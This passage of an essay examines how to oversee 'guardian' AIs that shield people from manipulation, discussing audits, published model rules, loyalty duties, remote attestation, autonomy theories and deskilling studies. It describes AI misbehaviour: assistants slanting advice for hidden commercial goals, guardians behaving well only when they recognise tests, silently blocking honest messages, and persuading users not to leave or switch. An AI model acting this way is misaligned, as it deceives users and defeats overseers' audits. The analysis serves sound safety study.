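Removing a guardian for a while to check its influence would give results that are hard to interpret. In the persuasion experiments, more than a third of the effect of one chatbot conversation remained after a month, so a two-week break would leave most of a guardian's influence in place. A six-month break might be long enough, but the person would be unprotected throughout. If their views changed, they might be recovering from the guardian's influence or coming under somebody else's.

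Someone also has to interpret the results, and a person whose judgement has changed may explain them away. While his judgement is still his own, the retired man could therefore ask his daughter to review his answers once a year, and agree that she may suspend the guardian if he has cut off two old friends on its advice. She might be wrong about the friends, or want his money herself, but she would still be a useful check because her errors can be unrelated to the guardian.

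### Independent audits

An outside auditor could check a guardian more independently than a client who has spent two years listening to it. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tests that would let people compare AI systems on how reliably they avoid bias, sycophancy and manipulation.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues indicates what auditors could find from conversations alone. Their detectors recognised exploitation about equally well whether or not the assistant was told to hide its goal. But they often couldn't tell whether a push came from a company's instructions or from the model itself. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 95 at this when the goal was open and between 53 and 61 when the assistant had to pose as a neutral adviser. Two human readers did little better than guess. When the assistant hid its goal by giving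 only plain facts, the detectors scored 48.

Training auditors on examples of hidden goals raised their score for unfamiliar models from 53 to 84. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the platforms hosting these assistants could require companies to register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look up the goals instead of guessing them. A register wouldn't reveal a goal that a company chose to leave out.

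Their method would suit guardians. To test for bias about the inspection law, an auditor could first ask the guardian about a similar law for lifts or restaurant kitchens, where its maker has nothing at stake. If the guardian puts the case for inspections first when discussing kitchens but last when discussing guardians, the auditor has evidence of bias that neither answer would provide alone. A guardian that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests, so the auditor's invented clients would need long and believable histories.

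The regress returns when auditors rely on AI. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying AI agents' claims, warns that any system in which one language model judges another "inherits" it. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models for manipulation, using GPT-4o both to play the human and to judge the results. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their errors as correct when it makes the same ones. An AI auditor would probably miss the guardian's manipulation most often where the two systems share a blind spot. Human reviewers should therefore check some of the conversations the AI auditor passed, as well as those it flagged.

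### Published rules of behaviour

An audit needs a standard, and some companies publish one. OpenAI's standard is its Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the document's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

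Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies to guardians. A model may point out that a user might come to regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The guardian that withheld the landlord's offer from the nurse who wanted to open a bakery would have broken this rule, even if it was right about the bakery.

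Published rules alone don't show whether a model follows them. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the new version of its rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Publication does let outsiders notice when a company changes its rules. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had moved a principle about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. An employee who discovers a secret instruction can also point to the public rule it breaks.

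Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic has published for its model Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to audit than character. An auditor can test whether a guardian ever delays a message without telling its user, but would struggle to test whether it is wise. Character also matters, because a guardian could follow every rule and still find a form of manipulation that nobody had thought to forbid.

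### Duties of loyalty and the right to switch

Doctors and lawyers also have knowledge that their clients can't easily check, and the law doesn't rely on clients to detect misconduct. Lawyers must put the client's interests ahead of their own, disclose conflicts and keep secrets. In English law and many systems derived from it, someone with a duty of loyalty usually has to hand over any secret profit from the relationship, even if the client lost nothing. A similar rule would be valuable for guardians, because a court could punish a maker for taking an advertiser's money without deciding whether anyone's mind had changed.

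The duty would have to fall on the maker, since nobody can fine or disbar a model. It would cover the maker's commercial deals and deliberate instructions, but would do much less about a guardian that had learned in training to flatter its users, because there would be no bribe to find and perhaps nobody who intended harm. It also works only if disloyalty is unprofitable, which is Hurwicz's condition for successful enforcement. If slanted advice about the inspection law would save a maker £100 million, and outsiders had a one in ten chance of proving it, the penalty would need to exceed £1 billion.

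A right to switch guardians would give makers a reason to be loyal before anything went wrong. It would work only if people could take their records with them. Those records should include the original messages, not just the old guardian's description of their preferences, because a biased guardian's description would pass its bias on to the new one.

But people use a right to switch guardians only when they are dissatisfied, and a guardian that manipulates them successfully keeps them content. It might also advise them to stay. A law could instead require each person to spend a month with a randomly chosen rival every three years, say, and then choose between the two. A month would be too short to undo much of the old guardian's influence. But the rival would have time to read the records and report the old guardian's apparent mistakes, though each maker would have an interest in finding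 fault with the other's guardian.

### Proving which guardian is running

Even a thorough audit is useless if the maker gives customers a different guardian from the one it submitted. The encrypted, tamper-proof servers that Gwern favours could prevent this through remote attestation. A chip in the server calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The customer's phone compares this fingerprint with the published one for the version the auditors approved, and sends messages only if they match. Because the messages stay encrypted outside the chip's protected area, the company that owns the server can't read them.

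Attestation would catch a maker that quietly replaced the approved model. It would also detect a special version that a government had ordered for one dissident, which test accounts would never receive. But the fingerprint has to cover the guardian's instructions as well as its weights. In the airline example, the honest and manipulative assistants used the same model and differed only by one hidden sentence in their instructions.

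Proof that a particular model is running doesn't prove that the model is loyal. A guardian that slants its answers only for undecided voters has the same fingerprint when it talks to them as when it talks to an auditor. People also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which then needs checking too. The chip is still an improvement, because it only signs fingerprints and can't persuade anyone.

Gwern's design adds another difficulty because his guardian's weights change whenever it learns from its owner. Within a day, its fingerprint would match no published one. The server could prove which model the guardian started from and which program had trained it since, but an auditor who had approved both would know little about what it had learned from two years of its owner's messages. The owner could allow a small inspection program onto the server to put test questions to a copy of his guardian,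 report a pass or a fail, and delete the copy. The program's code could be public and short enough for people to read, and it would have little opportunity to manipulate him because it could report only the result.

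## Dependence on a protector and personal autonomy

Even if inspectors could prove that a guardian AI was honest, people might come to depend on it so much that they no longer ran their own lives. One critic of personal guardians predicted that the models would do most of their owners' thinking, and that the owners could only hope the models stayed loyal. Whether people would lose their autonomy this way depends on what autonomy is, which philosophers disagree about.

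Suppose a woman's parents gave her an honest blocking guardian at birth and, at 30, she has never seen a manipulative message because the guardian has blocked them all. She is content, reasons well, reads widely, argues with her friends and sometimes changes her mind. But she might believe the first swindler who got past her guardian.

### Three accounts of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict acts on a craving he wishes he didn't have, while a willing addict is happy to have his. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin used a similar idea to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

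The guarded woman is autonomous on this view, because she has thought about what she wants and is glad to want it. But she might be just as glad if her guardian had spent 30 years steering her towards those desires. Dworkin tried to exclude such cases by requiring that nobody has subverted the person's ability to reflect. Under this requirement, whether she is autonomous depends on her past as well as on what she now endorses.

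John Christman argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. Roughly, it is her own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process and thought about it clearly and without self-deception. The same test works for beliefs. To apply it, someone could show the woman a log of everything her guardian had blocked, and she would probably be relieved to have missed most of it.

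But the log would also contain false alarms. If the guardian screened 100 messages a day and wrongly blocked one honest message in a thousand, it would withhold about 1,100 honest messages over 30 years. She might not mind losing most of them, but she might mind a great deal about a job offer blocked because it sounded too urgent, or a letter from an uncle blocked because his politics made him sound like a crank. On Christman's account, she is therefore autonomous about most of her beliefs, but perhaps not all of them. She would also judge the log by standards she learned under the guardian's protection.

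Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn to think for themselves with other people's help, and continue to need that help. Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth argued in *Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice* (2005) that autonomy requires self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, which people can keep only if others treat them in certain ways. On this view, support from others can be part of what makes someone autonomous. A guardian might provide such support if it treated the woman's judgement as worth consulting. The guardian that silently blocked messages for three decades did not treat her judgement that way, even if its reasons were kind.

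Marina Oshana took a stricter view in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), arguing that a contented person who lives under someone else's control is not autonomous, even if she endorses the arrangement. Her account would make the woman's autonomy depend on whether she can overrule her guardian or switch it off.

None of these accounts requires a person to be able to resist manipulation alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, also distinguishes losing a skill from losing control of one's life. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is no less free in any way that matters. The study makes an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately or act on their own values. Recognising manipulation is plausibly one of these skills, at least for someone whose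 guardian might fail.

### The argument from dependence

The case that dependence undermines autonomy has three premises:

1. Defences that people don't use get weaker.
2. People with weak defences can't judge their guardian and can't safely leave it.
3. Consent that people can't withdraw isn't consent.

If all three are true, someone who freely chose a guardian could, some years later, be living under it without their consent. The woman guarded since birth is in a worse position because she never consented and may never have developed the defences.

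The third premise needs some care, because people can validly consent to an operation that no surgeon can reverse. But an operation happens once, while a guardian keeps making decisions for years. Consenting to a guardian is closer to the case John Stuart Mill discussed in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future use of it.

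Even so, some people consent to arrangements they can't do without. A patient with kidney failure may die if she stops dialysis, but that doesn't make her consent worthless. She can find out what the machine does, refuse a session and move to another clinic, so she doesn't depend on any one provider. Similarly, a person who could never safely go unguarded might still consent to her guardian if she could replace it. The argument is much stronger against being tied to one protector than against needing protection.

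The second premise combines two claims. Judging a guardian takes different skills from resisting a manipulator. A person with weak defences can still check whether her guardian withheld a letter by asking her friends if they received it. Weak defences matter more when the guardian is dishonest, because it could then talk her out of her suspicions. They also make it risky to leave the guardian, since she would be unprotected until she found a replacement. Someone who first got a guardian at 40 is better placed than the woman guarded since birth, because he remembers what manipulation looks like.

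### How relying on a guardian differs from relying on a doctor

One reply is that people already depend on protectors. Patients rely on doctors to diagnose appendicitis, and readers rely on editors to check war reports, because few could do these things themselves. People use spam filters because hardly anyone wants to read all their spam. We don't usually think that this dependence has taken away their autonomy.

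The alternative could also be worse. Imagine that the guarded woman has a twin who grew up without a guardian, among AIs that persuade better than any human. The twin has had far more practice at resisting them. But if she usually lost, many of her beliefs came from influence that she would reject if she saw how it worked, so on Christman's account she is less autonomous than her sister. Frankfurt's test might not reveal any difference between them, because the twin may endorse everything that the AIs manipulated her into wanting. (This assumes far more powerful persuaders than today's.)

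People can depend on doctors and spam filters and still be autonomous. But they can usually tell when a doctor or a spam filter has failed them, and can go elsewhere. That may not be true of a guardian AI, so these examples don't show that depending on one is harmless.

| Protector | How people notice a failure | How they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | They stay ill, or a second doctor disagrees | They see another doctor |
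| Newspaper editor | Other papers carry the story | They read another paper |
| Spam filter | The sender phones, or they look in the spam folder | They turn it off |
| Advisory guardian | They compare its warning with the message | They ignore it or turn it off |
| Blocking guardian | Someone else tells them what they missed | They find another guardian or go without |

Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor controls both a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Patients don't rely only on their own vigilance, because the medical profession has responded with ethical training and with principles that protect patients' autonomy. Guardian AIs would need similar safeguards.

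A patient also tends to find out about a bad diagnosis because the pain continues, whereas a false belief may feel exactly like a true one for a lifetime. The woman guarded since birth has nothing to compare her guardian's choices with, which is a better reason for concern than her reliance on it alone. If she had a readable log, friends with different guardians and a real chance to switch, her position would be much closer to a patient's.

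### Whether unused defences get weaker

The first premise is a factual claim that researchers have tested mostly on skills other than resisting manipulation. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during bowel examinations, and they used it on some days and not on others.

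The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. With this many patients, the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they hadn't randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that the season, other changes over time or a different mix of patients might explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises caution about blaming AI alone.

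A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it. Doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and growing experience could have hidden a small loss of skill.

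Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. If something similar happens with manipulation, someone whose guardian screens her email but not her phone calls might be less alert on the phone than she was before she had a guardian. This is a guess, though, because manipulators study their targets' weaknesses, and nothing equivalent happens when doctors look for growths in the bowel.

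In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to groups, which gives stronger evidence about cause. In their first experiment, Americans worked on 12 fraction problems, some with an AI in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

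The way the researchers excluded weaker participants may have exaggerated that gap. A second experiment with 585 people corrected the problem. Those who had earlier AI help scored 71%, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. The difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. The session took about 15 minutes, so people are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions. More likely, they missed some practice or got used to quick answers.

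This relates to manipulation only indirectly, but a habit of giving up quickly could also make people less likely to argue back. How people used the AI may also matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. But people chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

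The closest test of a guardian AI is a month-long study of fake news. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their pictures were real. In each of three sessions, people judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They had become worse at spotting fakes but not at recognising real news.

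This looks like what the argument from dependence predicts, but there are reasons to doubt it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the AI, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Lasting damage to people's judgement should have shown up there too. No group did the same tasks without AI, so the later decline might come from boredom. Rani and colleagues had also removed in advance the items that their AI got wrong, which made relying on it unusually sensible.

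More worryingly, 18 of the 67 participants started out sceptical of the AI but became more confident in it over the month, and some said it had taught them to identify false information. The group as a whole was no better at identifying false information without the AI. People with a guardian may therefore be poor judges of how well they could manage without it.

### Letting an AI decide

People can also lose control of their lives by handing over decisions they are able to make themselves. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models check the conversations for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or let the AI make decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

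Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, some risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may not come back to tell the chatbot.

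User satisfaction may be an unreliable test of a guardian. In a separate collection of rated conversations, users gave above-average ratings to those with a moderate or severe risk and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower where users had acted against their values, probably because they had noticed and regretted it.

The study provides little evidence about how well people resist manipulation, because it covers one company's chatbot, looks at each conversation separately and can't show what the users would have done without AI. But it found a pattern that matters a great deal for guardians. When users described their partners' behaviour and asked whether it was manipulation, Claude often replied that the partner was manipulative or toxic, and sometimes told the user to leave. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a risk because users were accepting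 the AI's moral verdicts without thinking them through.

Yet a guardian's job is to detect manipulation, and it could do so in a way that leaves more of the judgement to the person. Suppose a man threatens to hurt himself whenever his girlfriend plans to visit her sister. Her guardian could point out that he has done this four times, each just before a visit, and ask what she makes of it. That would be more useful than silence and less presumptuous than calling him an abuser. It might be too little if she were in danger, and Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come first in an acute crisis.

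They also accept that deferring to someone isn't always harmful. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to follow another person's lead. The objection that guardians disempower people is therefore most convincing when a guardian issues verdicts its user never examines, and less convincing when it points out things she would have missed and lets her draw her own conclusion.

### Designs meant to preserve ability

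In the simplest such design, the guardian explains its warnings. It tells the user which technique a suspicious message uses and why that technique works. Forethought sketches a related tool, an AI coach that lets the user do most of the talking and asks questions, such as whether they want something or only think they should want it. Forethought warns that the people who would gain most may be the least willing to use one.

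Some evidence supports asking questions. In Rani and colleagues' fake-news study, people whose AI asked more guiding questions did slightly worse during the conversation but were later better at spotting fakes alone. However, the researchers examined many conversational strategies, and this link was weak enough to have been a coincidence. Questions can also improve a decision without teaching anything, as the cartoon dog's questions seem to have done.

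When little is at stake, it might help for the guardian to ask the person what she thinks of a message before giving its own opinion. She would get some practice judging messages and learn how often she and the guardian disagree.

A second design gives people practice against weakened manipulation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that the psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ to prepare it for the real one, psychological inoculation exposes people to a weak version of a misleading argument or technique. According to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, inoculation combines a sense that someone may try to mislead you with a refutation supplied in advance.

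Teaching people to recognise manipulation can work cheaply on a large scale. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The videos made viewers better at identifying those techniques and cost about five cents per view. However, recognising a technique in a test is easier than resisting it when a companion you love uses it.

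The effects also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which texts and videos could remain effective for a month, games wore off faster, and reminders helped the effects last. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says protection lasts at least a week, and up to three months or more with brief reminders. A guardian would be well placed to give those reminders because it would still be present as a lesson wore off.

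Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a different kind of practice. One group played a language model in training, choosing the next word and then picking the answers that would earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Afterwards, each of the 274 participants met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or recommended hotels.

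The game cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of a group would otherwise have agreed, about 37% would agree after playing. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Fan and colleagues tested people immediately after the game. Fewer people also gave to the charity, although those who did tended to give more. As with wardens, the training may have made people resist some requests they should have accepted.

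Practice therefore has to include honest messages, or people will just learn to be suspicious. A guardian could test a user on 20 manipulative messages and 20 honest ones and score both. Catching 18 of the manipulative ones would be decent evidence of skill, since a person who catches only 70% in the long run would do that well less than 4% of the time. But if the user also rejected 12 of the honest ones, the high score would mean very little.

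Asking a guardian to practise manipulation on its owner is dangerous because it would learn what works on her, and it could train her to distrust its critics by making all the manipulative examples sound like them. An independent body should probably write the exercises, and she should know beforehand that some of her messages will be tests.

The third design is gradual withdrawal. The guardian of the woman guarded since birth would start by blocking manipulation, then switch to warnings, and later ask for her opinion before warning her. Eventually it might stay quiet except when she was about to spend a large sum. If her practice scores fell, it would become more active again. Parents do something like this when they teach a child to cross the road, and she could have started at about the same age.

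Some evidence from education supports this. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse when they didn't have it, though a version designed to tutor them partly prevented the harm. There is much less evidence about guardians. Wachowiak and colleagues note that researchers rarely propose countermeasures to AI persuasion, and usually stop at building datasets and detectors without studying how a protector would affect its users. A company that sells guardians by subscription has little reason to make one that customers gradually stop needing.

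### Whether anyone can train against a superhuman persuader

An objection to all these designs is that practice against known tricks may not help if an AI can find the argument that works on a particular person, because it won't use a known trick. Similarly, a club chess player can train for years and still lose every game against a computer. Training might even make things worse by giving people the confidence to continue conversations they should have left.

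Current evidence gives this objection some support. The warning tested by Orchinik and Rand left about half of the AI's effect in place, even though their AI wasn't trying to evade it. They tested the warning on political questions where both sides usually have reasonable arguments, and they caution that its effectiveness may differ on other kinds of questions.

People can resist a persuader without having to win the argument if they adopt rules in advance, such as never sending money on the day someone asks for it, or talking to a relative before any large decision. The persuader then has to talk them out of the rule first, which is harder if someone else enforces it, such as a bank that holds large payments for a day. Limits on the length and speed of an AI persuader's replies would also help.

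Rules like these protect someone less against a companion that has had months to win her affection, because she may not want to keep them. She would probably need a guardian permanently against a persuader that good, as a kidney patient needs dialysis. Training could still help her with the easier task of noticing when the guardian has failed and being willing to replace it. For example, she can ask three friends whether they got a message that she never saw, which doesn't require out-arguing anyone.

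She might be unable to do even that if the guardian were a superhuman persuader and tried to keep her. She would then depend on people it hadn't been talking to, and the woman guarded since birth would need to have made such friends before anything went wrong.
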